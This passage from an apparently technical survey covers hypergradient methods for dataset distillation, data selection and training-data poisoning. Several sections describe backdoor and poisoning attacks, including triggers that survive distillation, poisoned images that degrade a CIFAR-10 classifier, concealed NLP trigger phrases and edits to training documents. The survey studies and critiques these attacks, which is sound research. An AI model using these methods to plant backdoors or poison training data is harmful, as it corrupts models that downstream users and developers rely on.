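4. Update the synthetic images to match this poisoned dataset, and return to step 1.

In step 2, DoorPing updates the trigger with a simple rule, amplifying a single unit, instead of computing a hypergradient. It relies on the distiller to carry the result into the synthetic images. DoorPing has to repeat this step because a trigger optimized only once lost its effect after several rounds as the network changed.

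The next table compares the success rates of the two attacks. "Distillation" is the method by Wang and colleagues, and "condensation" is the gradient matching method by Zhao and colleagues. ConvNet is a small convolutional network.

| Dataset | Method | Network | Trigger added before | Trigger updated during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Distillation | AlexNet | 69.2% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | Distillation | AlexNet | 12.8% | Over 90% |
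| CIFAR-100 | Distillation | ConvNet | 1.1% | Over 90% |
| CIFAR-100 | Condensation | AlexNet | 0.7% | Over 90% |
| CIFAR-100 | Condensation | ConvNet | 0.6% | Over 90% |

On CIFAR-100, distillation almost completely removed NaiveAttack's fixed trigger in three of the four settings, where the trigger succeeded no more often than it did on a network trained on clean distilled data. Distillation did not remove DoorPing's trigger, which the attacker kept adapting to the distiller. DoorPing also succeeded more than 95% of the time in most tests on smaller datasets, and its lowest success rate there was 69.3%, for AlexNet on condensed house numbers. DoorPing had little effect on ordinary accuracy. With AlexNet on distilled CIFAR-10, accuracy was 64.9% without an attack, 64.6% with NaiveAttack and 63.5% with DoorPing.

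The backdoor transferred to other architectures when the attacker used condensation with the ConvNet, but mostly did not with the older distillation method. Liu and colleagues suggest that the older method fits the images to one network, whereas condensation preserves more of the original data, including the trigger. If so, a distillation method that produces images useful for more architectures may also help a backdoor transfer to them.

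### Why some triggers survive

Chung, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks on Dataset Distillation*, look for a theoretical explanation. They distill with Kernel Inducing Points, which gives the trained model as a formula. They use that formula to derive a bound, determined by three quantities, on the model's error on images with the trigger.

The conflict loss is the error that remains when the model trains on the full poisoned dataset. It is large if the model cannot tell triggered images from clean ones, because no single answer can then fit both labels. The projection loss measures what the model loses when a few synthetic images replace the full dataset. Chung and colleagues compare it to what a 100-word abstract leaves out of a 10,000-word article. The generalization gap is the difference between the model's error on triggered images in the training data and its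 error on new ones. A bigger trigger tends to reduce this gap by making triggered images more alike.

The bound is more useful for designing triggers than for predicting success rates, because it multiplies the first two losses by the ratio of the dataset's size to the number of triggered images. If 1% of the images carry the trigger, that ratio is 100.

Chung and colleagues tested the effect of size by putting white squares on CIFAR-10 images and distilling the dataset to 100 images. They measured success with the kernel model and later trained a ResNet on the same kind of distilled data.

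| Size of the square in pixels | Success, kernel model | Success, ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 65.7% | 14.0% |
| 4 × 4 | 90.6% | 25.3% |
| 8 × 8 | 98.3% | 13.4% |
| 16 × 16 | 99.9% | 81.3% |
| 32 × 32 | 100% | 100% |

The kernel results follow the theory, but the small triggers mostly failed on the ResNet. The perfect score in the last row means little because the trigger replaces the entire 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 image. The attacker has only taught the model to give a blank white image a particular label. The ResNet was also a poor classifier, with accuracy between 23% and 29% on clean images.

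A second, more realistic attack, relax-trigger, blends a faint pattern into the whole image, with 30% of each pixel coming from the pattern and 70% from the photograph. The attacker optimizes the pattern to reduce the conflict and projection losses together. Computing the projection loss exactly would require distilling a new dataset after every change to the pattern, which is another bilevel problem. Chung and colleagues avoid this by distilling the clean data once and looking for a pattern that those synthetic images can already represent well.

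With 100 distilled CIFAR-10 images, relax-trigger succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 75.9% for a plain white overlay of the same strength and 80.0% for DoorPing. DoorPing's success rate had a standard deviation of 40 points, as would be expected if the attack worked perfectly in eight runs out of ten and failed completely in the other two. Clean accuracy was 41.7% with relax-trigger and 36.4% with DoorPing. On distilled traffic signs, relax-trigger succeeded 95.3% of the time and DoorPing 90.0%.

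Relax-trigger also requires less access. The attacker chooses the pattern before distillation starts and does not interfere with the distiller, so someone who can only poison the original data could use the attack if they had a good copy of the clean data to optimize the pattern. Victims who distill their own dataset may therefore still be vulnerable, although the evidence for this attack comes from a single distillation method.

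Chung and colleagues tested eight existing defenses on a ResNet and concluded that none reliably removes relax-trigger. Some left the backdoor in place, and others reduced accuracy too much. On the small CIFAR-10 set, the best defense still left the attack with about half of its original success rate. Defenses sometimes did better against the white squares. One filter reduced the success rate of the largest square from 100% to zero, while clean accuracy fell from 29.0% to 25.7%. Because accuracy was so low even before the defense, the tests give only a rough idea of how the defenses would work on a model in practical use.

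Later work also covers tampering after distillation. *Dark Distillation* (2025) describes an attacker who has a finished distilled dataset but not the original data, and who doesn't know how the dataset was distilled. The attacker first reconstructs images whose internal features resemble those of real ones, then uses them to put a backdoor into the synthetic images while keeping training close to normal. The paper reports success across several distillation methods and network architectures, and disputes the common belief that distilled datasets naturally resist backdoors. If the attack works as reported, a buyer has to trust everyone who handled the dataset after distillation as well as the company that made it. *InkDrop* (2026) also attacks distilled datasets, using invisible triggers.

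## Exact hypergradients for large training runs

Unrolling a long training run can fail because the stored states take up too much memory or because the hypergradient is too erratic to follow. Most of the methods described so far avoid both problems by using small models, looking only a few steps ahead or matching gradients. Engstrom and colleagues instead compute exact hypergradients for runs with thousands of steps and models with up to two billion parameters. They also adjust the training procedure in advance so that the hypergradient is steady enough to follow. They used this approach to select training data, poison it and tune a learning-rate schedule.

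### Recomputing states in reverse order

The backward recurrence needs the training states in reverse order. REPLAY, the algorithm by Engstrom and colleagues, saves a few of these states and recomputes the others by rerunning parts of training. Each rerun must reproduce the original states exactly, so the solver fixes the order of the examples, the random crops and flips, and every other source of randomness.

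The user chooses a number k, which sets how many states the algorithm saves at a time. For a run of T = 4,096 steps with k = 16, the procedure is:

1. Train the model once and compute ∇F at the final state.
2. Train again from the start and save 16 evenly spaced states, at steps 0, 256, 512 and so on up to 3,840.
3. Go back to step 3,840 and rerun the last 256 steps, saving every sixteenth state. The last of these is at step 4,080.
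4. Go back to step 4,080 and rerun the last 16 steps, saving every state.
5. Run the backward recurrence through those 16 steps and delete their states. Do the same for the 16 steps before them, and continue until the recurrence reaches the start of training.

The saved states form a tree with three levels, in which each state branches into 16 others. The solver holds at most 16 states per level, or 48 in total. Each level adds up to about one full run of training, so with the first run the model trains four times. In general, REPLAY needs on the order of k·log_k(T) saved states and 1 + log_k(T) executions of training. For 4,096 steps, the choice of k gives these options:

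| Branches k | Saved states | Executions of training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 13 |
| 16 | 48 | 4 |
| 64 | 128 | 3 |
| Save every state | 4,096 | 1 |

If one state takes up 1 GB, choosing k = 16 reduces storage from about 4 TB to 48 GB.

Saving some states and recomputing the rest is an old technique in computing, and Domke suggested it for unrolled training in 2012. Engstrom and colleagues believe they are the first to use this version to compute hypergradients through training. Unlike the reversible method of Maclaurin and colleagues, it works with optimizers that have no momentum and doesn't need special arithmetic.

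The backward pass adds further computation because a training step already contains a gradient, and differentiating through it takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass. The implementation also needed 32-bit numbers, which are slower than the shorter formats common in large training runs, and could not use the specialized software that speeds up ordinary training. One hypergradient therefore takes several times as much computation as training the model, and an outer problem may need dozens of them. But this multiple hardly depends on the number of outer variables, as with any use of the backward recurrence.

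### Metasmoothness

An exact hypergradient can still be useless, as Engstrom and colleagues found when they applied REPLAY to standard training routines. Many of the hypergradient values were infinite, and the hypergradients generally did not help the outer optimization. The chaotic example with one parameter has the same problem.

A gradient descent step reliably lowers the loss only if the gradient changes slowly. Suppose the hypergradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. Moving against the hypergradient by 1/β times its length then lowers the outer loss by at least that length squared, divided by 2β. If training is so sensitive that β is very large, the guaranteed improvement is almost zero.

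Metasmoothness measures how steadily the trained model changes. The test trains a model three times, with the setups u, u + hv and u + 2hv, where v is a random direction and h is a small number. The score compares each parameter's movement between the first and second models with its movement between the second and third:

S = Σⱼ dⱼsⱼ / Σⱼ dⱼ.

Here sⱼ is 1 if parameter j moves the same way both times and −1 if it reverses, and dⱼ is the distance between its first and third values. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is smoother. For example, suppose a model has two parameters. The first goes from 1.0 to 1.1 to 1.3, so it keeps its direction and covers 0.3. The second goes from 2.0 to 2.3 to 2.2, so it reverses and ends up 0.2 from its start. The score is (0.3 − 0.2)/0.5 = 0.2.

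If retraining scattered every parameter at random, the score would be about zero. A parameter's second value would lie between the other two only a third of the time, but d would be twice as large on average for those parameters, so they would cancel out the rest.

The test requires three ordinary training runs and no hypergradients, so numerical errors in REPLAY can't affect it. It uses the parameters rather than the outer loss, so one score applies to any outer objective. But it samples only one direction from one setup, and training could be less smooth in other directions or setups.

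Engstrom and colleagues used the score to compare training routines for ResNet-9, a nine-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The outer variable was a change to the pixels of 1,000 training images. They report that these changes make training smoother:

- Making the network wider.
- Placing batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network, before each nonlinear function instead of after it.
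- Scaling down the network's final outputs, by a factor of about ten in the poisoning experiment.

The poisoning experiment also used average pooling instead of max pooling. Max pooling passes on only the largest of several neighboring values, so a tiny change to an image can switch which value it passes on.

Adam divides each gradient by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. The slope of a square root is infinite at zero, so a parameter whose recent gradients were nearly zero can make the hypergradient explode. Adding a small positive constant inside the square root prevents this, and the size of that constant mattered for language models trained with Adam. Training was also less smooth when the maximum learning rate was much too high or much too low.

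The smoothest versions of ResNet-9 were nearly as accurate as the best ones and much easier to optimize through. The higher a version's score, the more the researchers could raise the validation loss by changing the training images along the hypergradient. This directly tested whether the score predicts how well such optimization works, though only for one network and one dataset. A later paper, *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026), uses hypergradients as rewards for text generators and assumes a form of metasmoothness in its proofs.

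### Selecting training data

DataComp is a competition to choose training data for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The organizers fix the model and the training procedure, and competitors choose image-caption pairs from a pool collected from the internet. The score is the average result on 38 tasks. Engstrom and colleagues entered the "small" version, which has a pool of 12.8 million pairs and a training run of 3,125 steps.

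Their outer variable was the number of copies of each pair in the training set. The loss can't be differentiated with respect to a whole number, so they instead computed how the final loss would change if the model received a little extra training on a pair at step 2,800. The algorithm adds a copy of the pair if the loss would fall and removes one if it would rise. Each outer step updates about an eighth of the pool, and the model then trains again on the new selection.

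The extra training affects nothing before step 2,800, so the backward recurrence only has to cover the last 325 steps, about a tenth of the run. The hypergradient gives the exact effect of this extra training, but it leaves out what a pair contributes early in training. The method is therefore partly a form of truncated unrolling, with a much longer window than earlier methods used.

Engstrom and colleagues report that their selection beat EcoDatum, the previous leader, by about as much as EcoDatum had beaten training on randomly chosen pairs. It overtook EcoDatum after only a few outer steps. They had about 80% of the original pool to select from, because many image links no longer worked. However, they computed the outer loss on examples related to 27 of the 38 test tasks, mostly from those tasks' own training sets. These examples did not overlap with the test sets, but they gave the algorithm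 direct information about what the competition rewards. Some of the gain may come from this information and not from better hypergradients.

The second experiment selected data for instruction tuning, which trains a language model to follow requests. The pool contained 270,679 examples from four public datasets. The experiment trained only a small set of weights added to Gemma-2B, a model with two billion parameters. It selected data separately for BBH, a test of reasoning, and MMLU, a test of knowledge. LESS is an earlier selection method.

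| Training data | BBH accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 35.2% | 41.2% |
| Selected by LESS | 35.2% | 41.8% |
| Selected with hypergradients | 36.7% | 42.5% |

The gains are small. BBH has 920 test questions, so 1.5 points is about 14 more correct answers, which could easily be chance. The MMLU gain is better supported because that test has 18,721 questions. The selection also overfitted. The algorithm adjusted 270,679 counts to reduce the loss on 23 examples for BBH and 57 for MMLU. As the optimization continued, the gap between the loss on those examples and on separate validation examples widened. Engstrom and colleagues used the validation examples to choose when to stop.

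### Learning a schedule

Implicit differentiation gives a hypergradient of zero for a learning rate, so tuning one is a natural use for exact unrolling. Engstrom and colleagues defined a schedule by its values at evenly spaced points in training, with straight lines between them. They started with a constant learning rate on CIFAR-10 and updated it with 50 descent steps using the hypergradient. The result matched the best schedule from a grid of more than 1,000 combinations of starting rate, peak rate, final rate and peak time.

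The method saves less computation than the ratio of 50 to 1,000 suggests, because each hypergradient takes as much computation as several training runs. The grid search can also run on many machines at once, whereas each hypergradient step has to wait for the previous one. Engstrom and colleagues do not recommend their method for tuning a few well-understood settings. They expect it to be more useful for large sets of hyperparameters that engineers have studied less, such as a separate learning rate for every layer.

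### Poisoning an image classifier

The same procedure produced an availability poisoning attack far stronger than earlier ones on deep networks. Engstrom and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into 40,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test images. The attacker could change 1,000 (2.5%) of the training images, setting their pixels and labels to any valid values.

The attack begins with ordinary images and repeats these steps:

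1. Train a ResNet-9 from new random weights on the clean and poisoned images, in a new random order.
2. Measure the loss on a batch of validation images and use REPLAY to compute its hypergradient for the pixels and labels of the poisons.
3. Move every value a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, then bring any invalid values back into range.

The attack reduced test accuracy from 92% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches on clean data. Under the same rules, gradient canceling, an attack by Lu and colleagues designed to make training stop at a chosen bad model, reduced accuracy by less than one point. The 14-point drop was more than five times the poison budget, whereas earlier attacks had rarely lowered accuracy by even as many percentage points as the percentage of data they corrupted.

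Using new weights and a new order in every round probably matters, as it did for MetaPoison, because it favors poisons that work across many runs. The metasmooth routine makes such poisons easier to find. Earlier unrolled attacks on convolutional networks had failed or had unrolled only a step or two of training. This result shows that hypergradients through a full run can work on these networks, at least if the training is smooth enough.

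A real victim has no reason to choose a metasmooth routine, so Engstrom and colleagues also added the finished poisons to the training set of a standard routine, without the changes they had made for smoothness. Accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, about 70% of the damage the poisons did under the metasmooth routine. An attacker can therefore use a smooth surrogate even when the victim's training is not smooth.

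The test is weaker evidence about victims who differ in other ways. The standard routine corresponded to the surrogate's, and the attacker knew the rest of the training procedure and all the clean data. Unlike Geiping and colleagues, who did so for gradient matching, Engstrom and colleagues did not test the poisons on a substantially different architecture. They also did not limit how much the attack could change an image, so a filter or a person checking the data might find the poisons. An attacker who had to keep the changes small would probably do less damage.

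The tenfold advantage over gradient canceling applies only when the poisons must be valid images. Lu and colleagues had reported larger losses from gradient canceling, but without that requirement, which Engstrom and colleagues imposed on both attacks. The requirement is reasonable, since an ordinary image file cannot hold a pixel brighter than white. Engstrom and colleagues also did not run their own attack with truncated or implicit hypergradients, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage depends on the hypergradients being exact.

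No independent group seems to have published a replication of the attack. The description gives the length of training as 12 epochs in one place and 18 in another, so anyone attempting a replication would have to work out which is correct.

### Reducing memory within each step

REPLAY reduces the number of states that the solver stores. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) introduces MixFlow-MG, a Google DeepMind method that reduces the memory needed to differentiate through each step.

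Each backward step of the recurrence multiplies the vector a by the Hessian. Software normally does this by running reverse-mode differentiation twice, once to get the training gradient and again to differentiate that gradient. A reverse pass must store the intermediate values of the calculation it differentiates, so the second pass stores those of the first. For a large network, these can take up much more space than the parameters.

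MixFlow-MG uses the fact that the Hessian is symmetric, so multiplying it by the vector a from the left or the right gives the same numbers. The product Ha is the rate at which the training gradient changes when the parameters move in the direction a. Forward-mode differentiation can compute this rate alongside the gradient and discard the intermediate values as it goes. The result is exact, unlike SAMA's estimate of a similar rate. The method requires changing only a few lines of code, so that each training step receives the gradient as a separate input.

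The standard method's memory use grows with the number of layers in a transformer. With MixFlow-MG, the memory for intermediate values does not depend on the number of layers, so it saves more memory on deeper models. Part of the saving comes from two further steps, recomputing some values within each block of layers and storing the training gradients for reuse.

Kemaev and colleagues tested language models with 57 million to 306 million parameters on three outer problems: learning a separate learning rate for each parameter, finding good starting weights, and weighting training examples. They unrolled two, four or eight training steps. In 80% of the configurations, memory use fell by about 75%, and the largest reductions exceeded 90%. Time per outer step fell by up to 25%, with a median of 12%.

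They then compared memory use for models of 44 million to 16 billion parameters. The savings reached about 90% on graphics processors and 96% on Google's AI chips. Above a billion parameters, the standard method would have needed more than ten times the memory of any available device, so the largest savings are relative to a program that nobody could run.

These percentages refer to dynamic memory, the space that the solver reuses at each step. The solver must also store the saved parameters and optimizer states for the whole window, and that storage still grows with the number of steps. MixFlow-MG alone therefore doesn't make it possible to unroll a full training run. It could in principle be combined with REPLAY, since MixFlow-MG reduces the memory used by each backward step and REPLAY reduces the number of saved states.

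### DataRater

Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, used MixFlow-MG to learn which text is worth training on. A DataRater is a small language model that scores any piece of text. Its 50 million parameters are the outer variable, so the number of outer parameters doesn't grow with the dataset. Engstrom and colleagues instead adjust a separate count for each example, which gives no information about new text.

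The researchers trained a rater with eight inner language models of 400 million parameters each:

1. Use the rater's scores to weight the texts in each training batch. Higher scores get higher weights, and the weights in a batch add up to one.
2. Train each inner model for two steps on the weighted batches.
3. Measure each model's loss on held-out text and compute the hypergradient for the rater's parameters through those two steps.
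4. Turn each hypergradient into an update with a separate Adam optimizer, average the eight updates, and apply the result to the rater.
5. From time to time, restart inner models from random weights so that the group covers different stages of training.

The finished rater scores the texts in the dataset, and the lowest-scoring ones are left out of later training. Calian and colleagues trained one rater for each of three web-text datasets and used a model of 50 million parameters to choose how much to discard. The best share to discard was 10% for C4, which was already heavily filtered, 50% for a less filtered version of C4, and 75% for the Pile, the least filtered of the three. These shares were also best for larger models.

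They then trained new models with 50 million to one billion parameters on the filtered text. Filtering improved 73 of the 84 results across the three datasets, four model sizes and seven measures. A billion-parameter model needed up to 46.6% less computation to match the performance of unfiltered training, even counting the computation used to score the text. The gains were large on the two less filtered datasets but small and mixed on C4.

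Training the rater takes an additional 58.4% of the computation needed to train a billion-parameter model. Even with the largest saving, a developer would have to train two such models to save computation overall, or one larger model if the saving holds at that size. The largest model tested was only two and a half times the size of the inner models, so the results do not show whether a rater would work equally well for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

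Low-scoring texts in the Pile included garbled characters, errors from scanned documents, long tables of numbers, private security keys and non-English text. The Pile is more than 97% English, so non-English text may score low only because it does little to reduce the average loss. A developer who wanted a multilingual model would need a different outer objective.

The outer objective also limits the rater's value against poisoning. In data hypercleaning, the validation examples are known to be clean. Calian and colleagues instead take the held-out text from the same source as the training text. If an attacker had poisoned that source, the held-out text would contain poison too, and the rater could learn to keep it. The method allows a separate trusted set, but they did not use one in their experiments.

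### How long the window should be

Calian and colleagues tried windows of one, two, four and eight steps and found that two worked about as well as four or eight. Forcing the weights in each batch to sum to one, as in the one-step method by Ren and colleagues, probably helps avoid the short-horizon bias that Wu and colleagues found for learning rates. But even eight steps is a tiny part of training, so the comparison doesn't show what a window of hundreds of steps would add.

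*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that longer windows are better. Its method divides a training run into 10 or 20 segments, and in some experiments uses the whole run as one segment. After each segment, it computes the hypergradient through that segment, updates the weights on the training examples and continues from the current model. At the end of the run, it restarts the model but keeps the learned example weights. Updating the example weights within a run takes much less computation than retraining the model for every update.

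They tested the method on reward models, which score a chatbot's answers and learn from pairs of answers in which one is preferred. The main training set held about 155,000 pairs judged by users of Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. The target was a set of 6,796 science, mathematics and programming pairs with more reliable judgments. On a separate test set of the same kind, learned weights gave a loss of 0.578, about 15% lower than with unweighted training. The best of three methods that discard low-scoring examples reached 0.619.

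Differentiating through only one step, or close to it, did significantly worse than differentiating through segments. Driss and colleagues suggest this may explain some earlier failures of data reweighting. Their result does not directly contradict the DataRater experiment, because the two studies used different models and outer objectives. A window long enough for identifying garbled web text may be too short for choosing examples that suit a specialized field.

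The search for weights is more useful for large models when it takes less compute. Driss and colleagues learned weights with a model of 0.5 billion parameters and used them unchanged to train reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The weights improved all three, and as with DataRater, only the small model needed hypergradients. A simple formula with 4,609 parameters, which computes a weight from a numerical summary of each example, worked about as well as learning a separate weight for each one. It also improved training on examples it had not seen.

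The outer objective can also be a measure that works poorly as a training loss. Driss and colleagues wanted a reward model to rank chatbots in the same order as human judges do. Ordinary training gave a rank correlation of 0.541, where 1 is perfect agreement. Training directly on a smooth version of the correlation gave only 0.325. Keeping the ordinary training loss and using the correlation as the outer objective gave 0.625.

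Another experiment added pairs that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. These pairs made ordinary training worse, especially when there were few human pairs. The learned weights on the bot data fell during optimization, and the reward model recovered in almost all cases. But the bots had not optimized their answers to defeat reweighting, so the experiment has the same limitation as earlier tests with random wrong labels.

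Driss and colleagues also prove a bound for a simple linear model with severely corrupted data. Suppose about half of the n training examples have wrong labels, and an ideal solver picks the fraction α of the examples, below one half, that gives the lowest target loss. As the label errors grow without limit, the chance that it picks any mislabeled example falls to at most exp(−n(½ − α)²). For 1,000 examples and α = 0.4, this is about 1 in 22,000. The guarantee depends on large errors that noticeably raise the target loss, so it offers little protection against a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged.

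This study is not an independent replication of the one by Engstrom and colleagues, because Andrew Ilyas worked on both. DataRater comes from a different laboratory and uses a different solver, so it is better independent support for the general idea of selecting data with hypergradients. Neither this study nor DataRater tests the poisoning attack.

### Predicting the effect of removing data

Exact hypergradients also give a more accurate influence function. *MAGIC* (2025), by Ilyas and Engstrom, replaces the implicit formula with a hypergradient computed through the actual training run. If every example starts with a weight of 1, the predicted outer loss for a new set of weights w is

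F(w) ≈ F(1) + Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1) · ∂F/∂wᵢ.

A researcher can predict the outer loss after removing a group of examples by adding up their hypergradients and subtracting the total from the current outer loss. One backward pass computes all the hypergradients. *MAGIC* reports nearly exact predictions by standard measures. The formula is still a linear estimate, like any influence function, so it should work best when the removed group is a small part of the dataset and training is metasmooth.

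Each model output that a researcher wants to explain needs its own backward pass, because ∇F differs for every output. Explaining thousands of outputs would therefore take thousands of hypergradients. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) builds on the same approach and describes one hypergradient as taking an amount of computation comparable to training.

*GUILD* (2026) applies MAGIC and REPLAY to robots that learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. The hypergradient estimates how much each demonstration helps or harms the final policy. These estimates can guide which demonstrations to collect next.

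## Optimizing text that language models train on

DataRater and the selection experiments by Engstrom and colleagues use hypergradients to set how much each existing text counts in training. Writing or editing text to suit an outer objective is harder because words are discrete. An attacker can follow a hypergradient by making a pixel slightly brighter, but can't make a similarly small change to the word "dog".

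A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of words and word fragments. Its first layer turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A solver can optimize the embeddings by following their hypergradient, but the result will almost never match the embedding of a real token. Early distillers of text kept the optimized embeddings anyway. Pakdamansavoji, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training* that embeddings made with BERT cannot train RoBERTa, and that replacing each one with the nearest token produces incoherent text that teaches a model little. A poisoner can't use embeddings, because victims collect their training data as text. Trying every possible text is also impossible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of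 20 tokens.

The hypergradient is also less reliable for replacing words than for adjusting pixels, because a word can't be changed by a small amount. Suppose the distiller in the two-point example can choose the synthetic label only from 3, 4.5 and 10, and starts with 3. The outer loss is 0.125 and its hypergradient is −0.25. Multiplying the hypergradient by the change in the label predicts that the loss will fall by 0.375 for the label 4.5 and by 1.75 for the label 10. In fact, the label 4.5 lowers the loss by only 0.094, to 0.031, and the label 10 raises the loss to 4.5.

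### Replacing one word at a time

*Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes an early attack on text that kept the hypergradient but used it only to suggest token replacements. The attack was meant to make an ordinary phrase act as a trigger. For example, a model that judges film reviews should call any review positive if it mentions a certain James Bond film. An attacker could do this by adding positive examples that name the film, but the victim could find them by searching for the title. The poisoned examples therefore could not share any tokens with the trigger phrase.

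Wallace and colleagues adapted MetaPoison and cite dataset distillation as a source of similar ideas. Their version looks only one training step ahead and averages the hypergradient over random batches as well as surrogates. The search uses this average to estimate how each possible replacement would change the attacker's loss, then measures the loss directly for the most promising ones. In the three-label example, the direct measurement would rule out the label 10.

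| Task | Intended effect of the trigger | Poisons | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | The Bond film's title makes a review positive | 50 | 49% |
| Writing replies to online comments | "Apple iPhone" leads to negative text | 150 | Nearly 20% |
| Translating German into English | "Iced coffee" becomes "hot coffee" | Up to 150 | Over 40% |

The review classifier had 67,439 training examples, so the 50 poisons made up less than 0.1% of them, and the classifier's ordinary accuracy fell by no more than 0.1 points. But concealment weakened the attack, as 50 poisons that contained the film's title worked 100% of the time. The concealment rule was also looser for translation, where the poisons could contain the word "coffee." All the victim models were newly trained or fine-tuned and had the same architecture as the attacker's.

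Many of the poisons were not fluent English (one read "J flows brilliant is great"), but they were still hard to filter out. Wallace and colleagues ranked the training reviews by how improbable they were under the language model GPT-2. The 622 most improbable reviews included only 18 of the 50 poisons, because many real reviews are also oddly written. A search based on the model's internal features found 42 poisons, but the defender had to inspect 1,555 examples and already know the trigger. Stopping training early weakened the attack but also lowered accuracy somewhat.

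### Hypergradients as rewards

A solver can avoid differentiating through words by optimizing the language model that generates them. The model gives every possible text a probability, and those probabilities can change by small amounts. Maekawa, Kosugi and colleagues trained such a generator for distillation in *DiLM* (2024), using a gradient-matching loss. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues later used exact hypergradients instead, in a method they call Dataset Policy Gradient.

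The method relies on reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn high rewards. The simplest reward would be the outer objective itself, measured after training a target model on the generated texts. But this gives one number for a dataset of thousands of texts and no information about which of them helped. Dataset Policy Gradient gives every text its own reward:

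1. The generator, a Llama 3.2 model from Meta, paraphrases a batch of Wikipedia articles.
2. A fresh copy of the target model trains on the paraphrases, each with a weight of 1.
3. The solver measures the trained model on the chosen metric. It then computes the hypergradient of that metric for every paraphrase's weight, using the method of Engstrom and colleagues.
4. Each hypergradient becomes the reward for its paraphrase. A high reward means that giving the text more weight would improve the metric. A reinforcement learning update makes the generator more likely to write texts like the ones with the highest rewards.
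5. The solver discards the target model and returns to step 1.

The weights stay at 1 throughout. Their hypergradients only score finished texts, so nothing has to pass backward through the choice of words.

An example with two texts shows why these scores make sense as rewards. Suppose the generator writes text A half the time and text B the other half, so a dataset of 1,000 texts has about 500 of each. If the probability of A rose to 51%, the dataset would have about 510 copies of A and 490 of B. Weighting the original 500 copies of A by 1.02 and the 500 copies of B by 0.98 would have the same average effect on the training gradient. The hypergradients for the weights therefore predict how the metric would respond to a small change in the generator.

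The two changes differ in their random variation around the average. Thrush and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the generator's update is small if the batches are large and the learning rate is low enough for the number of training steps. Their theorem assumes plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes an ordinary gradient step on each random batch, and a convex training loss, which has no negative curvature. The theorem supports the choice of reward but does not cover the successful experiments, because they used Adam and language models do not have convex losses.

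Thrush and colleagues chose strange metrics to test how precisely training text can control a model. In one experiment, the metric was how closely part of GPT-2's output weights matched a QR code. These weights form a table that converts the network's final internal values into a score for each token. The experiment used a 21-by-21 corner of the table and treated each weight as black or white, depending on whether training had raised or lowered it. After 200 rounds, training GPT-2 on the generator's paraphrases for 96 steps produced a QR code that a scanner could read.

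Each round used 98,304 paraphrases, and the whole experiment used almost 20 million. Thrush and colleagues ran it only once and did not test the generator separately on new articles. They examined the method more carefully with a smaller picture, the number 67 drawn in 42 weights, comparing optimizers and numbers of inner training steps while keeping the total number of paraphrases the same. In these smaller experiments, they tested each finished generator by training GPT-2 for 96 steps on paraphrases of articles the generator had not seen.

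Only Adam with 96 inner steps reproduced the picture perfectly. It came close on the first attempt and succeeded on the second, with a different sample of articles. Runs with more inner steps tended to be steadier, but the number of steps was only weakly related to the final score. When the generator instead had to reduce the overall size of the output weights, the version with one inner step stopped improving early. These experiments give some support to longer unrolling, but the choice of optimizer mattered much more. With SGD, the generator never learned to draw the picture or shrink the weights noticeably, even though Thrush and colleagues tried up to 14 learning rates.

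With a single SGD step, the reward for a text is the influence function with the inverse Hessian replaced by the identity matrix. Adam's rescaling adds further terms. The final test also used SGD, so a mismatch between optimizers does not explain why SGD failed.

**Learning an unstated goal.** In another experiment, the metric was a Llama 3.2 model's loss on passages in German, Spanish, French or Italian. The articles were in English and the prompt did not mention translation. With Adam, the generator still learned to write its paraphrases in the language of the passages. These runs used only one inner training step because Thrush and colleagues lacked the computing power for more. They then trained Llama 3.2 on 10 million tokens from each finished generator. The table gives its perplexity on separate test passages (lower is better).

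| Additional training text | German | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 133.9 | 204.3 | 89.2 | 129.3 |
| Paraphrases from the original generator | 141.0 | 218.4 | 97.3 | 145.0 |
| Paraphrases optimized with SGD | 98.7 | 53.6 | 47.8 | 86.9 |
| Paraphrases optimized with Adam | 64.0 | 31.1 | 33.1 | 43.1 |
| Real passages in the language | 43.8 | 17.9 | 21.9 | 29.9 |

The optimized text still helped in a training run far longer than the single step used to create it. The paraphrases in the SGD row lowered the perplexity even though they weren't in the right language, which shows that the simpler hypergradient carries useful information. Real passages worked best, so the method is more useful when nobody knows what the ideal training text would look like, as with the QR code.

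Thrush and colleagues warn that an adversary could use such a generator for subtle poisoning. Most of the paraphrases that encode the number 67 look like normal text, though one printed sample contains stray code. But the target models trained only on generated text, without the clean data that would hinder a poisoner. They were also small by current standards, and only the GPT-2 experiments unrolled more than one step.

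### Editing existing documents

Influence functions can also guide edits to documents already in the training set. *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) applies influence functions to a trained model, using a refined version of KFAC to approximate the inverse Hessian. The method finds the 100 training examples that work most strongly against the attacker's goal, edits them slightly, and repeats the last part of training with the edited versions.

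Rosser and colleagues first tested the attack on images, which avoids the problem of discrete words. They trained a small residual network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images for ten epochs, and the attack edited 100 of those images, about 0.2%. In each run, they tried to make the network assign a chosen class to one test image. They paired each of 200 test images with all ten classes, for 2,000 runs. The probability of the chosen class rose in every run, by 23 percentage points on average, and the share of runs in which it was the network's top answer rose from 10% to 37%.

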